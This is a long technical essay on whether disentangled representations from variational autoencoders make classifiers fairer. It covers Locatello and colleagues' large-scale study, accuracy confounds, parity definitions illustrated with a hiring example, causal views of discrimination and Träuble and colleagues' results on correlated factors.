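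Disentangling helps here because it makes y easier for a limited classifier to find. How much it helps depends on the classifier. Decision trees test one dimension at a time, so they are sensitive to how the factors are divided among dimensions. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of all the dimensions. If nothing penalises large weights, it makes the same predictions from the entangled and disentangled codes, so disentangling makes no difference to fairness.

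The argument is attractive mainly because nobody has to record s, or even know which factor is sensitive. Locatello and colleagues suggest that disentangled representations might prevent biases that people are not aware of. But nobody can check whether the target is independent of a factor they have not thought of. Locatello and colleagues also warn that a classifier trained on a disentangled representation may be less accurate than the best classifier for the original images.

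### The experiment with 12,600 models

For the experiment, Locatello and colleagues reused 12,600 variational autoencoders from their earlier study of unsupervised disentanglement. On each of seven datasets, all with independent factors, they had trained six methods at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting. The datasets are dSprites, Cars3D (cars seen from different angles), SmallNORB (toys under different lighting and camera angles), Shapes3D (a coloured object in a coloured room) and three harder versions of dSprites, which colour the shapes at random, add noise to the background, or use patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* as backgrounds.

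The team evaluated more than 90,000 gradient-boosted classifiers, all trained without the sensitive factor, and averaged the pairwise unfairness scores for each representation.

The average reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets, so some individual pairs may have scored considerably higher. Unfairness also varied widely between representations of the same dataset and was low for some, so the choice of representation matters even when the factors are independent.

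To find out whether disentanglement was related to these differences, Locatello and colleagues computed the rank correlation between unfairness and each of six disentanglement scores across the representations. The table lists the scores from the strongest association with lower unfairness to the weakest.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| DCI | How exclusively each latent dimension helps to predict one factor |
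| Mutual Information Gap | For each factor, how much more information its best dimension contains than the second best |
| BetaVAE score | How accurately a linear classifier can identify which factor was the same across a batch of images |
| FactorVAE score | The same ability, judged by which dimension varies least within the batch |
| SAP | For each factor, the difference in prediction error between its two best dimensions |
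| Modularity | Whether each dimension shares information with only one factor |

Locatello and colleagues report that all the disentanglement scores except Modularity were correlated with lower unfairness on all seven datasets. One of the conference's reviewers commented publicly that Cars3D looked like an exception.

The DCI score, which had the strongest association, uses trees trained to predict each factor to measure how important each latent dimension is for each factor. For each dimension, the importances are converted into shares that add up to 1, and the dimension's score is 1 minus the entropy of those shares, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With two factors, a dimension that is important for only one of them scores 1, a dimension with shares of 90% and 10% scores 0.53, and an even split scores 0. The final score is the average over dimensions, weighted by their importance.

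This is close to the property the theoretical argument depends on, since a dimension that helps predict only y is unlikely to make the predictions depend on s. The rest of the ranking fits the argument less well. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the Mutual Information Gap and SAP measure whether each factor is concentrated in one dimension. A dimension can mix two factors without lowering either score. Yet the Mutual Information Gap had the second-strongest association with fairness, while Modularity, which measures whether dimensions mix factors, had the weakest.

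### Accuracy as a rival explanation

Representations with higher disentanglement scores also tended to give more accurate predictions, and more accurate predictions tended to be fairer. Accuracy might therefore explain the association between disentanglement and fairness.

When y and s are independent, there is a simple reason to expect accurate predictions to be fair. Correcting every wrong prediction in a group would turn its distribution of predictions into the distribution of true values, so the total variation distance between the two is at most the group's error rate. The true values have the same distribution in every group. If all values of s are equally common, it follows that

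unfairness ≤ 2 × error rate.

A classifier with 99% accuracy therefore has an unfairness score of at most 0.02, however entangled the representation is. Higher accuracy lowers this limit, whether or not the representation also becomes more disentangled.

Locatello and colleagues tried to remove the influence of accuracy. For each representation, they found the five others with the most similar average accuracy and subtracted the mean of their scores:

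adjusted score = score − mean score of the five nearest neighbours

Suppose a representation has a DCI score of 0.50 and an unfairness of 0.08, while the five representations closest to it in accuracy average 0.40 and 0.10. Its adjusted scores are +0.10 and −0.02, so it is more disentangled and fairer than their average. If this happens consistently, accuracy cannot fully explain the link between disentanglement and fairness.

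Higher adjusted disentanglement scores were still generally associated with lower adjusted unfairness, but more weakly than before the adjustment. Modularity was again an exception, and on five of the seven datasets it was the only one. On Shapes3D, the association also did not hold for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. On SmallNORB, it also did not hold for the Mutual Information Gap, SAP or DCI, which had been the best predictor of fairness before the adjustment.

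Of the paper's three reviewers, one found it hard to see how subtracting the neighbours' scores removes the effect of accuracy, and another could not follow either the accuracy measure or the adjustment. The method is reasonable if the neighbours are comparable, but they can differ in ways other than accuracy. For example, strong regularisation limits how much information a representation contains and may also affect how well it separates the factors. Locatello and colleagues combined all methods and regularisation strengths. Comparing only training runs that differed in the random seed would have excluded the influence of regularisation.

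They also tested whether accuracy could help people choose a fair model without labels for s. They picked a dataset, a seed, a target and a sensitive factor at random. From the 36 models with that seed, they selected the one that predicted the target most accurately and compared it with a randomly chosen one. The more accurate classifier was also fairer 84.2% of the time. This figure measures how often the selection improved fairness, but not by how much.

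The reviewer who had questioned the adjustment was also confused by the reasoning behind this test and suggested drawing a causal diagram. The reviewer guessed that disentanglement might be a common cause of accuracy and fairness, so that the most accurate model would also tend to be the most disentangled and the fairest. The published paper includes such a diagram. It also states that accuracy would be a reliable guide if disentanglement were the only common cause, but concedes that this is probably false.

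When the factors are independent, unfairness is limited to twice the error rate. This suggests that the most accurate model would often be fairer even if disentanglement played no part. The 84.2% figure is useful for choosing among models, but it is weak evidence for disentangling. In a later doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) describes the figure as applying to "the models we considered" and writes that disentangled representations "might help" to train fairer classifiers.

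Modularity was the one score not associated with fairness, which also fits the accuracy explanation. Modularity does not reward a representation for making the factors easy to predict. In *A Sober Look*, Locatello and colleagues found that all the scores except Modularity were associated with higher accuracy on the versions of dSprites and, to some degree, on Shapes3D. They could not tell whether disentanglement improved the predictions or whether the scores partly measure how much information a representation contains. On Cars3D, however, the other scores were weakly associated with accuracy or not at all, so accuracy may not explain the results equally well on every dataset.

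The strong correlation between DCI and fairness may also arise partly because both are measured with similar trees. Locatello and colleagues calculate DCI with gradient-boosted trees trained on 10,000 examples, and the fairness study makes its predictions with the same kind of trees, trained on the same number of examples. If the trees that predict shape rely on a dimension that also encodes size, the DCI score goes down and the predictions of shape are likely to vary with size. The correlation shows that DCI is a useful warning sign for classifiers of this kind, but it is weaker evidence for other classifiers.

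A cleaner experiment would change how disentangled a representation is without changing its information. One could rotate a disentangled representation so that each dimension mixes several factors. Reversing the rotation would recover the original exactly, so any difference in unfairness between classifiers trained on the two versions would come from how the information is arranged. Repeating this with several kinds of classifier would show whether the benefit is specific to trees.

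### Other models, faces and the choice of fairness standard

Locatello and colleagues caution that their correlations depend on the models they included and might differ with other methods or settings. Later work found the same association in other models but did not fully separate disentanglement from accuracy.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the fairness test with models trained on pairs of images that share some factors. The factors were again independent, and higher disentanglement scores again went with lower unfairness. However, reconstruction loss, which measures how badly a model reproduces the training images, predicted unfairness just as strongly, and models with a low loss also tended to give more accurate predictions. The fairer models may therefore be fairer because they separate the factors better, or because they preserve more information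 about them.

Meo, Mahon and colleagues (2024), in *α-TCVAE*, compared six kinds of variational autoencoder, training each with five random seeds. Higher DCI scores again went with lower unfairness. They did not adjust for accuracy, and their own model generally did well on disentanglement and fairness while also matching or exceeding the others in predicting the factors.

None of the models learned a disentangled representation of CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. The DCI and unfairness scores were unrealistic, and another disentanglement score was zero for every model, although the labelled attributes could still be predicted well from the representations. Meo and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the many latent dimensions that faces require, which make disentanglement harder to learn and to measure. The evidence linking disentanglement to fairness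 therefore comes from datasets with a few well-defined factors, and it does not extend to photographs of people, where fairness would matter more.

Another reviewer asked what justifies the use of demographic parity. When y and s are independent, the groups have equal base rates, which removes the most common objection to it. Equalized odds would be stricter in this setting. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group for each true value of y. Since y is also distributed equally across groups, equalized odds implies demographic parity, but not the other way around. In the version of the job test where the predictor also has the applicant's language, the predictions are always correct for speakers and coin flips for everyone else. Both groups still get positive predictions half of the time, so the unfairness score is zero. Reporting accuracy separately for each value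 of s would reveal the difference.

NeurIPS published the paper despite the reviewers' reservations. The reviewer who had asked for the causal diagram was satisfied with the authors' response and raised the paper's rating to 8. The summary review (NeurIPS, 2019) calls the correlation important because it motivates further research on disentanglement. The evidence supports this modest reading better than it supports a recommendation to use disentangled representations for consequential decisions.

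The strictest limitation is the assumption that y and s are independent. The theoretical argument uses it to show both that r_s is useless for predicting y and that r_y is independent of s. Locatello and colleagues describe dependent factors as interesting but beyond the scope of their study, and Locatello repeats this in the thesis two years later. By then, Träuble and colleagues had begun to test correlated factors and found substantially more unfairness when the sensitive factor and the target are correlated.

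## What a perfect separation leaves when the factors are correlated

The additional unfairness that Träuble and colleagues found could come from the correlation itself or from their models' failure to separate strongly correlated factors. A hypothetical representation with perfectly separated factors isolates the effect of the correlation.

Suppose 100 people from group 1 and 100 from group 0 apply for a job. The target factor y is 1 for qualified applicants, and the sensitive factor s is an applicant's group. In group 1, 80 applicants are qualified, but in group 0 only 20 are. The representation has one dimension that depends only on y and another that depends only on s.

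### Observational and interventional parity

If the y dimension is always correct, a classifier can copy it and make no mistakes. That classifier selects 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a gap of 0.6. Each group's rate is 0.3 away from the overall rate of 0.5, so the pairwise unfairness score is 0.3.

Suppose applicants could be moved to the other group without changing their qualifications. Only the s dimension would change, and the classifier does not use it, so the predictions would stay the same. The classifier would select 100 of the 200 applicants if they were all in group 1, and also if they were all in group 0. A score based on the difference between these two selection rates is therefore 0.

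The score of 0.3 measures a violation of observational parity, which compares the groups as they occur in the data. The classifier does satisfy interventional parity, which requires predictions to stay the same when s changes and all other factors stay fixed. Causal inference has separate notation for the two cases: p(ŷ | s) describes the predictions for people who happen to have a value of s, and p(ŷ | do(s)) describes the predictions after somebody sets s to that value. If c stands for all the other factors, and setting s leaves them alone, then

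p(ŷ | s) = Σ_c p(ŷ | c, s) p(c | s)

p(ŷ | do(s)) = Σ_c p(ŷ | c, s) p(c)

The two formulas differ only in whether they weight the other factors by p(c | s) or p(c). Among the people observed in group 1, 80% are qualified, but if everyone were put in group 1, 50% would be. When s is independent of the other factors, the two weights are equal, so the two kinds of parity coincide.

A classifier can score 0 even when s affects individual predictions. Suppose it selects the qualified members of group 1 and the unqualified members of group 0. It selects 80% of each group, so its observational score is 0. Its interventional score is also 0, because half of all applicants are qualified and half are not. Yet moving any applicant to the other group would reverse the decision.

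Locatello and colleagues define their score with a formula containing p(ŷ | s), which suggests observational parity, but they describe comparing predictions "after intervening on s", which implies interventional parity. Their factors were independent, so the difference did not affect their results.

Whether the measure is interventional or observational matters when the factors are correlated. The appendix by Träuble and colleagues refers to the 2019 measure, which implies an intervention. But if they computed the mutual information in their main text on correlated data, it would be an observational measure, and even a perfect separation would look unfair. In the hiring example, the y dimension and the applicant's group share 0.19 nats of information.

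The interventional reading is more plausible. Träuble and colleagues report that some models trained on paired examples reached an unfairness score of zero. An accurate classifier could not score zero under observational parity if the test data had the same correlation as the training data. On the interventional reading, their scores measure how strongly predictions respond to the sensitive factor and exclude any disparity that comes from the different base rates.

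### When the sensitive factor is the better predictor

The classifier in the example ignores s because the y dimension is always right. Suppose instead that the y dimension is wrong for a random 30% of applicants in each group, while the s dimension is still exact. The separation is still perfect because the errors do not depend on s. The next table shows the probability that an applicant is qualified, given both dimensions.

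| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| y dimension is 1 | 90% | 37% |
| y dimension is 0 | 63% | 10% |

Both probabilities are above 50% for group 1 and below 50% for group 0. The most accurate classifier therefore selects everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It is right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a classifier that copies the y dimension, but its unfairness score is 0.5, the maximum by either standard.

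The argument for disentangling independent factors assumed that the s dimension adds no information about y beyond what the y dimension contains. When the factors are correlated, this holds only if the y dimension reveals y completely. Otherwise, the s dimension supplies some of the missing information about y, and a clean separation makes s easier for the classifier to extract.

In this example, the most accurate yes-or-no classifier switches from the y dimension to s once the y dimension is wrong more than 20% of the time. A classifier that outputs probabilities uses s if the y dimension has any errors. With an error rate of 10%, an applicant whose y dimension is 1 has a 97% chance of being qualified in group 1 but only 69% in group 0. An employer who requires a probability of at least 80% would hire nobody from group 0.

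Here group membership serves as a proxy for qualification. Discussions of proxies usually concern the opposite case, in which something like a postcode stands in for race. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys the existing definitions and concludes that there is no single clear one. Some are based on statistical dependence, some on causal effects and some on intentions. The classifier in the example has a strong statistical dependence on s and changes its predictions when s changes, but training for accuracy is enough to produce this without anyone intending it.

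Because the separation is perfect, deleting the s dimension removes all information about s except what y carries. The classifier then copies the y dimension and satisfies interventional parity, but it selects 62% of group 1 and 38% of group 0, which leaves an observational gap of 0.24 and a score of 0.12. If the y dimension has an error rate e below 50%, the remaining gap is 0.6 × (1 − 2e). The gap shrinks as the y dimension becomes less accurate and disappears only when that dimension is no better than chance.

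Real data usually contain other traces of the sensitive attribute, so deleting the attribute itself reduces the disparity less. CDEI, a British government centre for data ethics, removed sex from the inputs of a classifier trained on the Adult census data. The gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.174, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 84.9%.

*CAFP* (2026) proposes computing a prediction for each value of s and averaging them, instead of deleting s. The paper proves that this gives exact demographic parity if the two groups are equally large and s is independent of the other features. When s and the other features are dependent, averaging typically only reduces the disparity. In the hiring example with 30% errors, averaging the rows of the table gives every applicant a probability of 64% or 36%, depending only on the y dimension. With a cut-off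 at 50%, the selection rates are again 62% and 38%.

Apart from fairness, a practical reason to avoid using s as a proxy is that its correlation with the target may not hold elsewhere. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, collected 100,000 face images from photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and found that correlations between sensitive attributes and other labels differed substantially among the four kinds of image. The classifier that predicts from group membership would fall from 80% to 50% accuracy if it were used where half of each group is qualified, while the classifier that copies the y dimension would still be right 70% of the time.

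### What equal selection rates cost

In the hiring example, a classifier that sees only the exact y dimension can achieve observational parity only by ignoring qualifications. Suppose it selects qualified applicants with probability a and unqualified ones with probability b. It then selects a share 0.8a + 0.2b of group 1 and 0.2a + 0.8b of group 0, which are equal only if a = b. To select equal shares and still favour qualified applicants, the classifier has to use s to treat the groups differently.

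Even then, it has to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a yes-or-no classifier satisfies observational parity, the error rates of the two groups satisfy

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p(y = 1 | s = 1) − p(y = 1 | s = 0)|

The right-hand side is the difference in base rates, which is 0.6 in the example. The proof again uses the fact that a group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by at most its error rate. Parity requires both groups to have the same selection rate r, so the error rate is at least |0.8 − r| in group 1 and at least |r − 0.2| in group 0. For any r, these two distances add up to at least 0.6 because together they cover the distance from 0.2 to 0.8.

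The bound applies to every representation and every classifier. With two equally large groups, it limits accuracy to 70%. A classifier can reach this limit by selecting 50 applicants from each group. In group 1, it selects 50 of the 80 qualified applicants and rejects the other 30. In group 0, it selects all 20 qualified applicants and 30 unqualified ones. Each group has an error rate of 0.3, so the two error rates sum to exactly 0.6.

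Any common rate between 20% and 80% satisfies parity and gives the same sum, but the choice of rate changes how the errors are split between the groups. At 80%, the classifier makes no mistakes in group 1 and is wrong about 60% of group 0. At 20%, it is the other way around. If group 0 made up only 5% of the applicants, the overall error rate at 80% would be 3%, which would hide the 60% error rate in group 0.

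The next table compares five classifiers for the hiring example. "Noisy" means the y dimension is wrong 30% of the time. In the noisy case with equal rates, the classifier selects the 50 applicants in each group who are most likely to be qualified, breaking ties at random.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Selected, group 1 / group 0 | Observational score | Interventional score | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
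| Copies exact y | 100% | 80% / 20% | 0.30 | 0 | Yes |
| Exact y, equal rates | 70% | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.19 | No |
| Noisy y and s, most accurate | 80% | 100% / 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Copies noisy y | 70% | 62% / 38% | 0.12 | 0 | Yes |
| Noisy y and s, equal rates | 60% | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.10 | No |

Both classifiers with equal selection rates violate interventional parity, because moving an applicant from group 1 to group 0 would improve their chance of selection. A useful classifier in this example can satisfy either kind of parity but not both, apart from perverse rules like the one that selects unqualified members of group 0.

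When parity holds only approximately, Zhao and Gordon show that the errors must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the remaining gap in selection rates. They also ran an experiment on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least $50,000. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second to infer gender from the first network's representation, and penalised the first when the second inferred gender correctly.

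| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Removing most of the gap lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The original errors already added up to 0.275, more than the 0.197 difference in base rates, so the bound alone did not require the network to become less accurate. Increasing the penalty from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points to the overall error and hardly reduced the gap further. The bound is therefore most restrictive for predictors that would otherwise be very accurate, such as one that reads y from a perfect representation.

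How a classifier achieves equal rates also matters. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that, under general conditions, the most accurate rule with equal selection rates uses a separate threshold for each group. This rule ranks applicants within each group by their probability of being qualified and selects the same share from the top of each ranking. Applying it requires knowing each applicant's group when making the decision, which anti-discrimination law may prohibit.

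Some methods try to avoid the prohibition by using s only during training. The trained classifier does not receive s as an input, so it has to equalise the rates through other features correlated with s. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with invented hiring data in which men have more work experience than women. A classifier trained to select men and women at similar rates favoured applicants with long hair, although hair length had nothing to do with the job. It helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom a classifier trained without the similar-rates requirement would have hired.

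*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a similar effect in university admissions. A method of this kind can admit more women by favouring applicants in fields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields such as machine learning. This puts women who choose a male-dominated field at a disadvantage. A perfectly disentangled representation makes such indirect methods harder, because deleting the s dimension leaves the classifier with no substitute for it. An employer who wants equal selection rates would have to use s openly.

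### Should the selection rates be equal?

The case for equal rates depends on why 80% of one group and 20% of the other count as qualified, and these percentages are compatible with several explanations. Employers may have denied members of group 0 the training the job requires. Assessors may have been biased, making the recorded difference partly or wholly false. Or group 0 may contain more people early in their careers.

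Biased labels are a strong argument for observational parity, because parity does not depend on the labels. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and half of each group is qualified. Assessors wrongly record 30 unqualified members of group 1 as qualified and 30 qualified members of group 0 as unqualified, so the recorded shares are 80% and 20%. A classifier that copies these records appears perfectly accurate, but it selects every qualified member of group 1 and only 40% of the qualified members of group 0.

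Selecting 50 people from each group, in order of recorded qualifications, would equalise these chances at 62.5%. However, parity would spread the assessors' errors evenly without correcting them. Accuracy measured against the true qualifications would fall from 70% to 62.5%, and better assessments would help more.

The other common reason for parity is that a real difference between the groups may be unjust. In the example, 80 of the 100 people the accurate classifier selects are from group 1, although the groups are the same size. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that demographic parity is equivalent to a measure of whether the people selected are representative of the population. Representation can be a goal in itself, for example when members of a profession serve as role models.

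The objection is that equal selection rates do not remove the cause of the difference. If members of group 0 lack training, hiring 30 of them for work they cannot do may harm them, unless the employer also trains them. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* warns more generally that reducing a measured disparity without considering its causes and the consequences of the remedy can worsen injustice.

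*Conditional demographic parity* is a compromise for cases in which some differences are legitimate. It requires equal selection rates only among people with the same value of a control feature w:

p(ŷ | s = 1, w) = p(ŷ | s = 0, w) for every w.

*Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a society in which women earn less than men partly because they work fewer hours. Equalising total income would then mean paying women more per hour. If one believes that equal work deserves equal pay, it makes more sense to compare men and women who work similar hours.

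Admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the standard example. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Among applicants to the same department, women were, on the whole, admitted slightly more often than men. Equalising the overall rates would have made it even harder for men to get in.

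Controlling for a feature can also reveal a larger disparity. In the textbook's synthetic hiring data, the highest and lowest selection rates among men, women and non-binary applicants differ by 12 percentage points. The difference is 4 points among applicants with the lowest test score but 33 points among those with the highest, so the test scores do not explain the disparity. The 33-point figure is uncertain because only 22 non-binary applicants had the highest score.

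Choosing the control feature is difficult. Someone who thinks that women work fewer hours because they have to look after children may not accept working hours as a justification for lower income. With enough control features, one can explain away almost any disparity, including one caused by discrimination.

If the control feature is y itself, conditional demographic parity becomes equalized odds. The case for equalized odds is that a qualified applicant's chance of selection should not depend on their group, and neither should an unqualified applicant's. According to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), it also "prohibits abusing A as a proxy for Y", where A is the sensitive attribute. The classifier that selects everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0 violates equalized odds, since it selects every qualified applicant in group 1 and none in group 0.

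Accuracy parity, a weaker standard considered in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), would not detect this. It requires only that the error rate be the same in each group, so, like equalized odds, it allows a perfect classifier. But it also allows selecting all of group 1 and none of group 0 regardless of individual qualifications, because this rule makes errors for 20% of the applicants in each group.

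Equalized odds and observational parity are incompatible for any useful yes-or-no classifier when base rates differ. If the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups, then

gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates.

Copying the exact y dimension gives a demographic parity gap of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and copying the noisy dimension gives (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.24. The gap is zero only if qualified and unqualified applicants have the same chance of selection.

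The main weakness of equalized odds is that it assumes the labels are correct. In the example with biased assessors, the classifier that copies their records satisfies equalized odds perfectly when measured against those records. Equal error rates may also cause unequal harm, since rejection may be worse for members of group 0 if they have fewer other opportunities. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives equalized odds by comparing how much people benefit from decisions, but the derivation holds only if the benefit of a decision does not depend on the group.

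*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that demographic parity and equalized odds are both special cases of equality of opportunity, so appealing to equality does not settle the choice between them. They differ in what they assume people deserve. Demographic parity assumes that the groups are equally deserving on average, whatever their true labels, as the online textbook's chapter *Philosophy* explains. Equalized odds assumes this only among people with the same label.

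### Causal accounts of discrimination

Causal methods are meant to distinguish between explanations that produce the same statistics. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and look for paths from the sensitive attribute to the prediction. They call a variable "resolving" if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way one accepts as non-discriminatory. A path that does not pass through a resolving variable is a sign of discrimination.

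In the Berkeley case, gender may affect admission through the choice of department. Someone who regards that choice as a resolving variable will accept the resulting difference in admissions and look only for a direct effect of gender. But the difference may be unacceptable to someone who thinks schools had discouraged women from applying to less competitive departments.

In the hiring example, this approach can give opposite results for the classifier that copies y exactly. If group membership and qualification have a common cause but neither affects the other, no path leads from s to the prediction, so the classifier does not discriminate in this sense, despite the gap of 0.6. If members of group 0 are less qualified because employers refused to train them, a path leads from s through y to the prediction, and whether the classifier discriminates depends on whether one accepts y as a resolving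 variable.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no purely observational criterion, including demographic parity and equalized odds, can distinguish such cases in general, even for the best possible predictor. The best argument for a causal account is that it makes people state which causes they believe in and which they consider acceptable.

Interventional parity assumes that y is an acceptable basis for decisions, because holding all other factors fixed blocks any effect that s has through y. If refused training caused the difference in qualifications, changing people's group early in life would also change their qualifications, and the selection rates would differ by up to 0.6. A score of 0 rules out only an influence of s that does not go through another factor. This is the kind of fairness that a perfect separation makes possible, and it will satisfy only people who accept decisions based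 on y.

With people, unlike rendered images, it is often unclear what it would mean to change only one factor, such as race or sex. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore suggest intervening on more manageable proxies, such as a name on an application. They call a predictor free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to different values does not change the distribution of predictions.

Removing the proxy from the inputs is enough to eliminate its influence on the prediction if the proxy does not affect any of the remaining features. Otherwise, the predictor may have to use the proxy to cancel its influence through those features. In a linear example, a feature x rises by β for each unit of the proxy p, and the prediction is λₚp + λₓx. Setting λₚ = −βλₓ cancels the proxy's effect, while setting λₚ = 0 leaves its effect through x.

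*Counterfactual fairness* applies the causal approach to individuals. It requires that a person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to a different group. Unlike interventional parity, it allows the change of group to affect the person's other characteristics, as specified in the causal model. The classifier that copies y can therefore violate counterfactual fairness if group membership affects qualification.

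All these judgements depend on a causal model that the data usually cannot confirm. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, points out that people with different causal models can disagree about how far the same criterion holds. In the hiring example, an employer might believe that qualification differs between the groups because of age, while an applicant blames past discrimination. They could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the classifier is fair.

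## What disentangling models learn from correlated data

The hiring examples assumed a representation that separates qualification from group membership. Träuble and colleagues studied whether six common disentangling methods can learn such a representation when the factors are correlated, and found that they mostly cannot. They prove that a model fits correlated data better if it mixes the factors. In their experiment with 2,880 models, mixing increased and predictions became less fair as the correlation got stronger.

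### Why matching the data rewards mixing

A variational autoencoder's prior has independent dimensions, so a model that encodes each factor in its own dimension also treats the factors as independent. Suppose foot length and height are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. About 10% of people then have above-average feet and below-average height, but a model with one dimension per factor would generate such people 25% of the time. It would assign too much probability to people with rare proportions and too little to ordinary photographs. A model that encodes overall size and relative foot length avoids this, because those two quantities are independent in the data.

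Proposition 1 of Träuble and colleagues makes the argument general. It assumes that the prior p(z) is fixed and has independent dimensions, that the true factors have a distribution p\*(c) in which they are dependent, and that some smooth, smoothly invertible map f\* turns p\*(c) into p(z). A model can then reproduce the distribution of the images exactly if and only if its representation is entangled. The proof has four steps:

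1. Let f be the model's map from factors to latent dimensions. Since the prior is fixed, f determines how often the model generates each combination of factors: p_f(c) = p(f(c)) × |det J(c)|, where J is the Jacobian of f.
2. The proof assumes that the model turns factors into images in the same way as the true process. Any mismatch between the images then comes from a mismatch between the factors, so KL(p\*(x) ‖ p_f(x)) = KL(p\*(c) ‖ p_f(c)).
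3. If the representation is disentangled, J has one nonzero entry in each row and column, and its determinant is the product of those entries, apart from the sign. Thus p_f(c) splits into one term per factor, and the generated factors are independent. The true factors are not, so the divergence is above zero.
4. A model that is free to mix factors can use f = f\*. The divergence is then zero, and by step 3 this model must be entangled.

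The last step proves that some entangled model is optimal, not that all of them are.

The proof also shows how much log-likelihood a model loses by disentangling. The best disentangled model gives each factor its correct individual distribution but treats the factors as independent. The average log-likelihood it loses per image is KL(p\*(c) ‖ Πᵢ p\*(cᵢ)), the total correlation of the true factors. For foot length and height, this is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats.

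### What the proposition leaves open

Proposition 1 concerns the best possible likelihood, but a variational autoencoder maximises only a lower bound on it, and the six disentangling methods change that objective further. Training may also stop at a suboptimal solution. Träuble and colleagues therefore conclude only that such methods "might have a bias against disentanglement", and they ran their experiment to test whether other features of the models could overcome it.

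Step 2 is exact if every image reveals the factors behind it. Otherwise, a disentangled model may still match the data. In the job test where applicants pass only if they can do the job and speak the language, the data are only passes and failures. A model that treats ability and language as independent can reproduce any pass rate, however correlated the two really are. This matters less for rendered images, which usually show most of their factors clearly. The smooth map f\* also requires continuous factors, but the factors in the experiment take a limited number of values.

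Nor does the proposition determine how the factors will be mixed. With a correlation of 0.8, the code

z₁ = c₁,  z₂ = (c₂ − 0.8c₁)/0.6

has independent standard Gaussian dimensions, so it is optimal. It is entangled because z₂ depends on both foot length (c₁) and height (c₂). But z₁ is a pure measure of foot length, and a classifier that uses only z₁ can predict long feet without responding to height at all. Entanglement in the sense of Proposition 1 therefore does not always make predictions unfair. It depends on which mixture the model learns and which factor somebody wants to predict.

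### An experiment with 2,880 models

Träuble and colleagues used three image collections: Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, which shows a robot arm. They made five training sets, each with one correlated pair of factors, and sampled the other factors uniformly.

| Variant | Images | Correlated pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shapes3D | Object size and azimuth (the viewing angle) |
| B | dSprites | Orientation and horizontal position |
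| C | MPI3D | The arm's two degrees of freedom |
| D | Shapes3D | Object colour and object size |
| E | Shapes3D | Object colour and azimuth |

They drew the two correlated factors from

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / (2σ²))

where α rescales c₂ to the range of c₁. (The paper defines α as c₂ᵐᵃˣ/c₁ᵐᵃˣ, which appears to be upside down.) The most common combinations lie on a straight line from the smallest values of both factors to the largest, and σ, the correlation strength, is the width of the band around that line as a fraction of the factors' range. At σ = 0.2, a small object seen from the largest angle is about four millionths as likely as a combination on the line. At σ = 0.4 it is 4% as likely, and at σ = 0.7 it is 36% as likely. An infinite σ makes the factors independent.

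If the factors could take any value in their range, σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 would correspond to ordinary correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. At these settings, the best disentangled model would lose about 0.43, 0.08 and 0.01 nats per image, respectively. These losses are small compared with the more than 20 nats that a code for all the factors of dSprites took in the experiment by Burgess and colleagues.

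For each training set and correlation strength, the team trained 180 models, using six regularisation settings and five random seeds for each of the six methods. Variants A, B and C have four correlation strengths each, and D and E have two (σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.4), so there are 16 combinations and 2,880 models in total. All models have ten latent dimensions and the same network architecture.

### Measuring how two factors share dimensions

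Träuble and colleagues computed a pairwise entanglement score to check whether the correlated factors had become mixed. Like the DCI score, it starts from how important each latent dimension is to trees that predict each factor. An invented example with three factors and three dimensions illustrates the score.

| Factor | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Azimuth | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
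| Floor colour | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The importances become the weights of links in a graph that connects factors to latent dimensions. One removes every link weaker than a threshold and raises that threshold step by step. The score for a pair of factors is the highest threshold at which they are still connected. All three factors are connected at first. Floor colour separates from object size and azimuth once the threshold passes 0.06, so its score with either of them is 0.06. Size and azimuth stay connected through z₁ until the threshold passes 0.55, so their score is 0.55.

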